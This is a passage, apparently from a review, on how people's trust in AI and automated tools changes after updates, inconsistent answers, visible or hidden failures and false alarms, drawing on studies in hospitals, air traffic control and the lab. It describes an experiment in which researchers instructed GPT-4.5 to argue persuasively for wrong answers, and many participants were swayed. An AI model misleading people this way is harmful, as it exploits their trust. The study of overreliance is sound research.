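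The alternative is to teach users about the new version. Bansal and colleagues consider this a useful complement but doubt that it is enough. Experts have little time for repeated training if updates are frequent. It may also be impossible to write a notice describing the change, because a retrained classifier can differ from the old one in ways that nobody can summarise.

### Noticing that an update has made things worse

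The new errors in the game cost the player money straight away, but users of other tools may have to judge for themselves whether a new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people do this. Its 280 participants trained a program that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, they corrected the program's moves, and the researchers then offered them the ready-made version that best agreed with the corrections. The researchers told everyone that an update could make the program better or worse.

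Most participants saw the old and new versions play side by side before choosing between them. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, participants who saw the board they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for those who saw the board where the scores differed most.

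Guessing between the two versions would have been right half the time, so people who relied on the familiar board chose worse than chance. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that updates help. That assumption had some basis, since in a further group, which received each update automatically, the new version was better across the boards in 65 per cent of comparisons. What people saw on the familiar board may also have been accurate but unrepresentative, because corrections made on one board could improve play there and harm it elsewhere. A doctor who judged a new version by her last few patients would face the same difficulty.

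The participants were not experts and had shaped the program themselves, so they may have been more hopeful about each update than hospital staff would be about updates from a supplier. Users may also react to changes in the explanations given with the answers. Wang and Yin (2023), cited by Solomon and colleagues, found that such changes affect how accurate and consistent people think a tool is.

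An operator who gets no side-by-side comparison has to infer the change from individual successes and failures. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, examined how people respond to such outcomes. In their data, 240 people each worked through 30 cases with an AI, ten in each of three areas: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each case they learnt whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of cases the estimate did not change.

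On average, the estimates moved about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would imply. Those that changed at all moved about 95 per cent as far. Biswas and colleagues warn that people whose estimates stayed the same may still have learnt something, but rounded their answers or shifted their opinions too slightly to report it. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten past cases. Under their formula, one more success should raise her estimate to 9 ÷ 11, or 82 per cent, and one failure should lower it to 8 ÷ 11, or 73 per cent. Many people would not bother to report a rise of two points. Estimates were indeed more likely to change when the result differed more from what the person expected.

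These estimates are of how often the AI is right, not where it errs. An incompatible update like the one in the assembly-line game raises the AI's overall accuracy. A user who tracked only that accuracy could correctly conclude that the tool had improved and still accept its new errors.

### Different answers to the same question

Users can also find it hard to learn where a tool errs even when it has not been updated. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions about safety and social bias to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They asked each question three times in each of four conditions, using either the ChatGPT website or the interface for programmers, with or without web search. On up to 21 per cent of the questions, the three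 answers did not all agree. Web search generally made the answers less consistent.

A person notices this variation only when she asks again or when a colleague gets a different answer. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) reports a study of 19 people, nearly all students. Each participant saw a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. The researchers asked participants to imagine that each set came from asking the question on ten separate occasions. Seeing ten answers instead of one made no statistically significant difference to trust, measured by questionnaire. With so few people, each looking at only one of four questions, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

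The interviews suggest that people reacted to variation in opposite ways. One participant, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about." Another thought that varied answers about who invented the light bulb showed how much the model knew, and a third found variation more human. Participants who asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn got answers that differed in wording and emphasis but reached the same conclusion. Some of them said their trust had not fallen, and one said that if she always got the same main answer, she would not even check it on Google.

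It is risky to stop checking a tool's answers because they agree. The logic puzzle asked which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. In one set of ten GPT-4 answers, eight began by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong. Newer models handle such puzzles far better than GPT-4, but any tool can repeat a mistake, as the flight planner did with its route between the storms.

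Visible inconsistency can also be a useful warning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. One participant said she trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. Another noticed that ChatGPT had changed the date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, questioned it further and arrived at the right answer.

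Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight binary questions with help from a fictitious language model, "Theta", which was wrong half the time. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's false answers tended to sound plausible. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
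|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. When the explanation contradicted itself, 69.7 per cent of people agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83.3 per cent when it did not.

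That is a useful drop in overreliance, but most people still accepted an answer that the text beneath it contradicted. Among those who saw no explanation, about 73 per cent agreed with the wrong answers. The contradictions therefore did little more than cancel the extra persuasion of an explanation. Kim and colleagues also found the contradictions in text that ChatGPT had produced, rather than planting them. They occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

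Visible inconsistency can therefore rightly make people rely less on wrong answers. It can presumably also lower their trust in a sound tool, for example when a model gives a correct answer but muddles a detail in the explanation. There is less evidence for this second effect. None of Theta's correct answers came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment could not measure how many correct answers people would have rejected because of one. The Jupiter interviews suggest that users forgive changes of wording when the conclusion stays the same. An operator who needs a single decision, such as whether to admit a patient, may be less forgiving when the conclusion changes.

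### Conflicting explanations of a correct alert

Many clinical tools use separate software to explain a prediction by estimating which facts about the patient contributed most to it. Different methods can produce different lists of facts for the same patient and the same risk score. Computer scientists call this the disagreement problem.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Each participant saw two cases from a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. In both cases the alert was correct, and two explanation methods each listed three main reasons for it. In the first case, only one method listed the vital sign that had triggered the alert. In the second, both listed it but ranked it differently.

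The conflict did not trouble the clinicians much, provided the alert was accurate. They saw an alert as a reason to examine the patient, which they would do whichever list they read. One senior doctor remarked that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would probably always take a warning seriously, even if the explanation was poor. The clinicians were more concerned about false alarms and predictions that contradicted their own judgment.

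Their tolerance had limits. Three of them said ambiguous reasons could cause confusion, and one doctor thought information out of context might make him less certain. Clinicians also wanted explanations to fit their understanding of the patient. Two of the 14 linked the need for explanations to experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, said junior staff need them more than senior staff.

Eleven of the 14 participants had used decision support before, but none of those tools used AI, and in the interviews they saw a prototype on a screen. More importantly, Rahman and colleagues showed them only correct alerts. A clinician on the ward has to respond before she knows whether an alert is correct, and a list of reasons that makes no sense may be her only early sign that it is false. If she has learnt to disregard senseless reasons because the alerts are usually right, she will miss that sign.

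## How trust falls after a failure

How far trust falls after a failure depends on whether the operator notices the failure and what she thinks it shows about the tool. The clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed tolerated puzzling reasons for an alert because the alert was correct. They would have drawn a different conclusion about the tool from a false alert, and another from learning that the supplier had tuned it to save the hospital money.

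### What trust rests on

Lee and See sorted the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works, and whether that way of working suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. These grounds resemble the ones on which people trust each other: a colleague's ability, integrity and goodwill. For the software that scores patients' risk of deterioration, failures might look like this:

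| Basis of trust | What the nurse wants to know | A failure that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Is it right, and does it work when I need it? | A patient with a low score collapses an hour later |
| Process | Does it reach its scores in a sensible way? | The same data produce two different scores |
| Purpose | What did its makers build it for, and in whose interest? | The supplier has tuned it to keep intensive care beds free |

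A single event can affect more than one basis of trust. Suppose the nurse sees an absurd score for a teenager. If she knows that the developers built the software using only adults' records, she can conclude that the hospital is using it outside its purpose, and distrust it for teenagers while still trusting it for adults. If she does not know this, she has seen only a bad score, and she may trust the software less for everyone.

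In *Trust in Automation, Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), people operated a simulated pasteurisation plant. Their distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. It is hard to say how this carries over to a hospital records system with several kinds of alert, since a nurse might think of the alerts as separate tools or as one computer.

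A failure of purpose could damage trust most widely. One wrong score gives the nurse a reason to doubt similar scores, but if she learns that the supplier wanted to keep beds free, she has a reason to doubt every low score, including the correct ones.

### Experiments with visible failures

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, also used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run its pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust repeatedly while the researchers introduced faults. Trust fell after a fault and then recovered over several runs. Lee and Moray therefore included the operator's previous trust, as well as the plant's current performance and faults, in the equation they fitted to the ratings.

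In a second paper, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), they also considered operators' confidence in their own manual control. Operators tended to use the automatic controllers when they trusted them more than they trusted themselves, and to take over when they trusted themselves more. Suppose an operator's trust falls from 8 to 6 on a ten-point scale. If her confidence in her own control is 4, she will probably leave the controllers on, but if it is 7, she will probably switch them off. The same loss of trust can therefore change one person's behaviour but not another's, which may be one reason why trust and use correlate weakly across people.

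Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) studied decision aids rather than controllers in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Participants judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated detector. They expected the detector to be reliable before they used it, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the detector might err did not change its performance, but participants who received the explanation trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

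Errors on easy tasks can reduce trust more than errors on difficult ones. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid. In their first study, one group's aid missed targets only on easy trials and another's only on difficult ones. In the second, some aids erred only on difficult trials, while others also erred on easy ones, either by missing a target or by raising a false alarm. People whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, which lowered their overall performance. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

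Trusting a tool less after it fails at an easy task is reasonable if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for software. A human assistant who cannot find a target in plain view is unlikely to find a hidden one. But software can have difficulty with different tasks than people do. A program that reads X-rays might overlook an obvious break and still detect hairline fractures that most doctors miss. A doctor who stopped using it after that error would lose its help with the fractures she was most likely to miss. Operators can also detect errors on easy tasks themselves, so they may trust such a tool less partly because they notice more of its errors.

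Visible errors lowered trust in all of these experiments. A meta-analysis of research on trust in robots by Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) is consistent with this, since trust was more strongly associated with the robot's performance than with the characteristics of the person or the surroundings.

### A formula for gains and losses

Guo and Yang (2021) expressed these changes in a simple formula in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It takes its name, the Beta model, from the probability distribution behind it:

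trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds to a and each failure adds to b. The starting values of a and b represent what the operator expected before she used the tool. A failure can add more than a success, which makes trust fall faster than it rises. In the example below, a and b both start at 1, and the illustrative weights are 1 for a success and 3 for a failure.

| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
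| Before use | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After ten successes | 11 | 1 | 0.92 |
| After one failure | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| After ten more successes | 21 | 4 | 0.84 |
| After 23 further successes | 44 | 4 | 0.92 |

It takes 33 successes to make up for one failure, although the failure has only three times the weight of a success. Trust returns to its old level only when the ratio of a to b is back to 11 to 1, so adding 3 to b requires adding 33 to a. In general, the number of successes needed is the weight of the failure times the ratio of a to b before the failure.

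When a tool has a long good record, one failure lowers trust less, but trust takes longer to recover. After 100 successes trust stands at 0.99, and one failure lowers it only to 0.96. It then takes 303 successes to get back to 0.99. An operator who uses the tool twice a day would need about five months without an error to regain that trust, though she might hardly notice so small a loss.

The formula also gives the level at which trust settles if a tool's accuracy stays the same for a long time. For a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, this is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75. Guo and Yang's model describes ratings of trust, so a rating of 0.75 need not mean that the operator expects one answer in four to be wrong. If it did, she would permanently underrate the tool.

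Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. They estimated starting values and weights separately for each person, and the predicted ratings were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that some people adjusted their trust much as the formula implies, some had trust that swung widely, and some never trusted the drones much.

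Separate work by Yu and colleagues, reviewed in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), supports giving failures more weight. It found that system failures affect trust more than successes do. The smooth adjustment is more doubtful, because the formula changes trust after every outcome, whereas the people Biswas and colleagues studied left their estimates unchanged about two thirds of the time.

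The formula also assumes that the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust, and that the operator knows which answers were failures. Experiments can check both assumptions.

### Early errors and the operator's expertise

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) varied the order of errors and kept everything else the same. They analysed results from 111 people who reviewed 40 pictures of insects and spiders, each with a name that supposedly came from an image classifier. A highlighted area showed which parts of the picture the classifier had used. About half the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology or a related subject, and the rest knew little or nothing about insects.

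The names were right for 19 pictures and wrong for 21. One group saw all the correct names first, and another saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures, and at the end they estimated the classifier's accuracy. With the weights used above, the Beta model gives a final trust of 20 ÷ 84, or 0.24, in either order.

Experienced participants who saw the correct names first reported higher trust on average over the eight ratings. The Beta model also gives them a higher average, because they gave several ratings before they saw any errors. The result alone therefore does not show that first impressions last.

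The accuracy estimates are better evidence, because people made them after everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. Experienced participants who had seen the correct names first gave significantly higher estimates than those who had seen the errors first. Order therefore had a lasting effect on how accurate they thought the classifier was, contrary to the Beta model. Its effect on trust at the end is less certain. When experienced participants and novices were taken together, the difference in trust between the two orders on a questionnaire after the task was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

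The participants' comments help explain this. Of the 28 experienced people who saw the correct names first, 21 said that their trust started high and then fell. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only 8 reported any increase in trust. Eleven said they had never trusted the classifier, and 5 said their trust had fallen, even though the classifier had been improving. One person noticed the improvement but had already lost trust because the earlier mistakes "were too scandalous."

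Users were right to distrust a classifier that was wrong more than half the time. Early errors would do harm if they caused the same distrust of a good tool, such as one that a hospital switches on before its technicians have connected all the data. Nourani and colleagues did not test that case. The two orders they tested were also extreme, with about 20 errors in a row, whereas most operators would see a few errors scattered among correct answers.

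The novices, by contrast, trusted the classifier in both orders and overestimated its accuracy, presumably because they could not tell a wrong name from a right one. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices who could judge the errors might react as the experts did. If the same pattern held on a hospital ward, a senior nurse would lose trust in a failing tool while a junior colleague, with less knowledge to fall back on, would keep following it.

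### Failures that the operator does not notice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly controlled whether people found out about errors. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could.

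The adviser's track record came from the first four conversations, in which it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether she adopted its answer. Only some groups learnt the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Followed an adviser that had always been right | Followed one that had been right half the time | Followed one that had always been wrong |
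|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 people in conversations) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (203 people in conversations) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, people had little confidence in their own answers to the final questions, so they were easy to persuade. In the third, the final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The adviser therefore argued for a wrong answer in every final conversation, while participants were on average 95 per cent confident of the right one.

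People relied less on a bad adviser only if they found out that it had been wrong. In the third experiment, 67 per cent of people who received feedback followed the adviser that had always been right, compared with 21 per cent for the one that had always been wrong, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned people to the feedback groups at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the results.

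An unnoticed failure therefore need not reduce reliance, and a brittle tool can fail without any outward sign. If nobody on the ward learns that the scores for teenagers are wrong, the staff may continue to follow them as they follow the good ones. In the Beta model, an operator who mistook each wrong answer for a correct one would come to trust the tool more. In the second experiment, however, reliance showed no systematic change from one conversation to the next.

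The 67 per cent figure also shows that a good record can mislead people. After seeing the adviser proved right four times, two thirds of these people gave up a correct answer they had been sure of when the adviser contradicted it. Their trust matched the adviser's record, but they could not tell from that record whether its next answer would be right. An operator faces the same difficulty when a tool that has worked well for her is used in conditions its designers did not foresee.

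Some people who received no feedback had reason to suspect the adviser but did not act on it later. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, people accepted its answer 83 per cent of the time if it was always right and 53 per cent of the time if it was always wrong. They had evidently resisted many of the false arguments. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed the two advisers equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

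People sometimes relied on the adviser even after confirmed failures. In the first experiment, people rated the adviser that had always been wrong at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61 per cent still took its answer on the final question. They were unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. This fits Lee and Moray's finding about self-confidence, because a person who thinks she is guessing may prefer advice from a source she distrusts to her own guess. When people were confident in their own answers, only 21 per cent switched to the answer of the adviser with the bad record, which was not significantly more than chance.

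Participants also had trouble telling a failure of performance from a failure of purpose. The adviser with the bad record had given wrong answers because the researchers had told it to. People in the first experiment rated how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors, and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to mislead. They gave the two explanations almost the same ratings, 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

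Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and then falls rather than grows, but their data only partly support this. In the third experiment, 67 per cent of participants who had received feedback followed the adviser with the perfect record, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. Confirmed successes thus seem to have raised reliance, just as confirmed failures lowered it.

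Most participants in these three experiments were students, the conversations lasted a little over a minute on average, and participants were not paid for correct answers. A clinical score also comes without persuasive arguments. But some participants in the third experiment received only a one-line hint naming an answer, and the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25 per cent followed hints that had always been right and 6 per cent followed hints that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. Persuasive language made people more likely to follow the advice, but with or without it, they needed feedback to tell good advice from bad.

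### Whether people forgive machines less than people

An operator who notices a tool's error might judge it more harshly than she would a colleague's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave its name to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts more accurately. People were especially reluctant to choose the algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

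Later research does not support the general dislike of algorithms that the term "algorithm aversion" implies. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that people give more weight to advice if they think it comes from an algorithm, a tendency known as algorithm appreciation. Both aversion and appreciation can occur if people start out with a favourable view of algorithms and turn against them after seeing errors, as Dzindolet and colleagues' participants did with the soldier detector.

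In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people sought advice from either GPT-5 or other participants, and learnt the correct answers. In the final conversation, 90 per cent of people followed GPT-5 if it had been right all four times, and 55 per cent did if it had been right twice, a difference of 35 percentage points. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference of 6 points that could easily be chance.

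People still followed the machine with the mixed record slightly more often than the humans with the perfect one. The drop resembles the harsher judgment that Dietvorst and colleagues describe, but the machine had much more trust to lose. It is also unclear whether people were judging the machine as a machine. The researchers never told participants which kind of adviser they had, and 53 per cent of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. That belief made no significant difference to how often they followed the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers gained little from being right because they often explained correct answers badly.

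Ahn and colleagues found that seeing a tool's results, errors included, can increase trust. In two online experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They made each prediction alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some also learnt after each case what the couple had decided. The researchers chose a task that AI does better than people.

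They measured trust by behaviour, using the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a person first says 40 per cent, sees the AI's 60 per cent and settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 1 if they settled on 60, 0 if they stayed at 40, and −0.5 if they moved away from the advice to 30. Under the earlier definitions, this weight measures reliance.

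Explanations of how the AI made its predictions had no dependable effect on how much weight people gave its advice. People who learnt the outcomes gave it more weight overall. But those who followed the AI and then found that their own first estimate had been better gave its advice significantly less weight in later cases, and often moved away from it. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

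The results of Dietvorst and colleagues and of Ahn and colleagues may differ because their participants had different choices. Dietvorst's participants had to pick one forecaster for everything, so they had to accept all of the algorithm's future errors or give up its help altogether. In Ahn's speed-dating task, people could take some of the advice in each case. Most decision support tools also allow this, so an operator who loses trust may adjust less towards the tool's answer long before she stops consulting it.

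### Reports of a collapse in trust among clinicians

Studies of clinicians might show whether professionals react this way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Most did so by asking people how much they trusted the tool, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 measured how well trust matched the tool's performance. The review reports that studies documented "trust collapse" after clinicians saw errors, even when the tool's performance stayed within expected bounds, but neither of the two studies it cites for this fits the description well.

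*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-ray images and often give a first opinion on them. Each participant looked at three examinations of an arm or hand and judged whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced an AI, followed by the AI's verdict and stated confidence. They rated their trust from 0 to 5 at the start, after each examination and at the end.

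| Mean trust (0 to 5) | Start | After each examination | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Qualified radiographers | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Trust fell by 0.7 points in both groups, a clear but moderate decline. Rainey and colleagues did not test the decline statistically, and 16 of the 94 participants gave no final rating. The AI performed worse than expected, so lower trust was an appropriate response. It had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study (57 per cent).

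It is less clear what the radiographers were responding to, because the researchers withheld the correct answers. Without help, participants were right about 52 per cent of the time, so when they disagreed with the AI, it was right about as often as they were. Some may have trusted it less because of answers that were correct. An operator who isn't told the correct answers can therefore lose trust in a tool because of a correct answer, as well as keep trusting one that is wrong.

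Although trust declined, the AI still raised average accuracy, from 52 per cent without it to 61 per cent after people saw its verdict. Students changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by about 4.

The other study the review cites, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a member of the research team as the nurse. Each doctor saw six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw doses presented as an AI's recommendation, and said whether she would stop them if a machine were about to give them.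 The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and made two of the six unsafe by setting doses far too high or too low.

Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, which shows that they could often recognise a dangerous error. They also stopped 29 per cent of the recommendations that the researchers considered safe. Festor and colleagues report no measure of trust over the six cases, so these figures do not show a collapse in trust.

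The study's design allowed a comparison of doctors' trust before and after a failure. The first case was always safe, and the unsafe ones came at different points for different doctors. If an unsafe recommendation damaged trust in the AI, doctors should have stopped a larger share of the safe recommendations after it than before it. The published results do not include that comparison.

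## False alarms, missed events and when ignoring a tool is reasonable

What an operator does in a single case depends on how much she trusts the tool, how confident she is in her own judgment, how busy she is, how much time and effort it takes to check the advice, and who will take the blame for a mistake.

Self-confidence led Lee and Moray's plant operators to take over from the automatic controllers, and a lack of it can lead people to rely on a tool. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, for the specialists who read them. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), they report evidence that readers relied on the software when a cancer was hard to detect, even if they did not trust it.

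A busy operator may also depend on a tool while knowing its flaws. Alberdi and colleagues report Wickens and Dixon's argument that people do this to save attention for other tasks. Checking a tool's advice takes attention too. Mammogram readers want to understand why the software marked each spot, which can leave them less time to search the rest of the image. A reader could therefore miss a cancer because of the software even if she rejected all its advice.

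Operators can be blamed for ignoring an alert, so they have a reason to respond even to alerts they consider worthless. A nurse will have to explain why she ignored an alert that proved true, but probably not why she answered ten false ones. Melissa Baysari, who studies human factors at the University of Sydney, thinks this is unfair. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, she argues that organisations that keep adding alerts shift responsibility to clinicians, who must work out which ones matter.

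### Acting on alarms and relaxing in silence

When a tool that warns of problems is silent, its silence implies that all is well. Operators can therefore respond to the tool in two ways, by acting when it warns and by relaxing when it is silent. Joachim Meyer, who studies responses to warnings, named the first response compliance and the second reliance. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, because both are reliance in the wider sense of acting on a tool's output.

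In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance (acting on an alarm), and misses should weaken only reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm). If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has reason to doubt the alarm but no reason to worry about a fire when it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people respond this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no help, and a second had a spoken alert that was always right. Two other groups had alerts that were right in 60 per cent of trials but made opposite kinds of error. The researchers told participants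 which kind to expect.

| | Alert prone to false alarms | Alert prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failures announced | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms in the 40 trials without a failure | 32 | 0 |
| Average time to respond after a true alarm | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| How often people agreed with the alert when it was wrong | 35% | 5% |

As expected, participants whose alert was prone to misses responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect alert. But they kept looking at the gauge when the alert was silent, and their joystick control suffered.

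False alarms weakened people's responses to both alarms and silence. People who had heard many false alarms took longer to act on a true alarm than people with no alert took to report a failure (1.69 seconds against 0.91). When their alert was silent, the gauge was always fine, yet they controlled the joystick worse during silence than people with the perfect alert. They also detected failures less well than people with no alert.

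Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people conclude the alert is error-prone both when it sounds and when it stays silent. They also point out that the group with false alarms heard 72 alerts in 80 trials, compared with 8 for the group with misses, so the interruptions themselves may have caused some of the harm.

Each group had only eight students, and the error rates were extreme. Participants also saw a green or red flash after every trial, showing whether they had been right. On a hospital ward, staff may discover a miss hours later or never, so misses would probably weaken their reliance on the absence of an alarm less.

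### The cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

The cry-wolf effect is a slow response to true alarms after many false ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect among working controllers. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities, noting whether each alert was true, whether and how soon an aircraft changed its path, and whether two aircraft came too close.

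Of these air traffic control alerts, 47 per cent were false. But facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more cases of aircraft flying too close together. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

That last finding suggests why false alerts did so little harm. A controller's radar screen shows her the same aircraft that the software monitors, so she can often see a conflict coming and needs the alert only as a backup. Dixon's students could also look at the raw data, but reading the gauge took their attention away from the joystick.

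Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, and controllers elsewhere may face many more false alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. The estimates were based partly on whether controllers responded, so they could be too high if controllers ignored some true alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace and judged 313 false.

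### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A tool can produce mostly false alarms even if its sensitivity and specificity are high. Suppose a hospital ward's deterioration software scores 10,000 patients, 1 per cent of whom will deteriorate seriously, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90 per cent.

| | Deteriorates | Does not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
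| Silence | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, about 8 per cent, are true. False alerts outnumber true ones because 99 per cent of the patients are well, so flagging a tenth of them produces more alerts than flagging nine tenths of the few who are ill.

Let p be the share of alerts that are true, B the benefit of responding to a true alert, and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding to every alert is better than ignoring every alert if

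p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here, that means B must be more than 990 ÷ 90 = 11 times C. If the benefit of catching a deterioration is only 5 times the loss from a false response, answering all the alerts brings a benefit of 90 × 5 = 450 and a loss of 990, so the nurse would do better to ignore them. If the benefit is 50 times the loss, the total benefit is 4,500 and the total loss is still 990, so she should answer them all.

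Some warnings easily meet this test. Alberdi and colleagues note that pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from their collision-avoidance system as genuine. A mid-air collision is so much worse than an unnecessary climb that obeying makes sense even if most messages are false. Similarly, if 313 of 315 conflict alerts are false, a controller should still act on them if the benefit of preventing a conflict is more than about 157 times the harm of an unnecessary turn.

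Whether responding to alerts is worthwhile also depends on where a hospital uses the tool. In an intensive care unit where 10 per cent of patients deteriorate, the same software would give 900 true alerts and 900 false ones for every 10,000 patients. Responding would then be worthwhile as long as B exceeded C. A nurse could therefore be right to answer the alerts in that unit and ignore them on the general ward.

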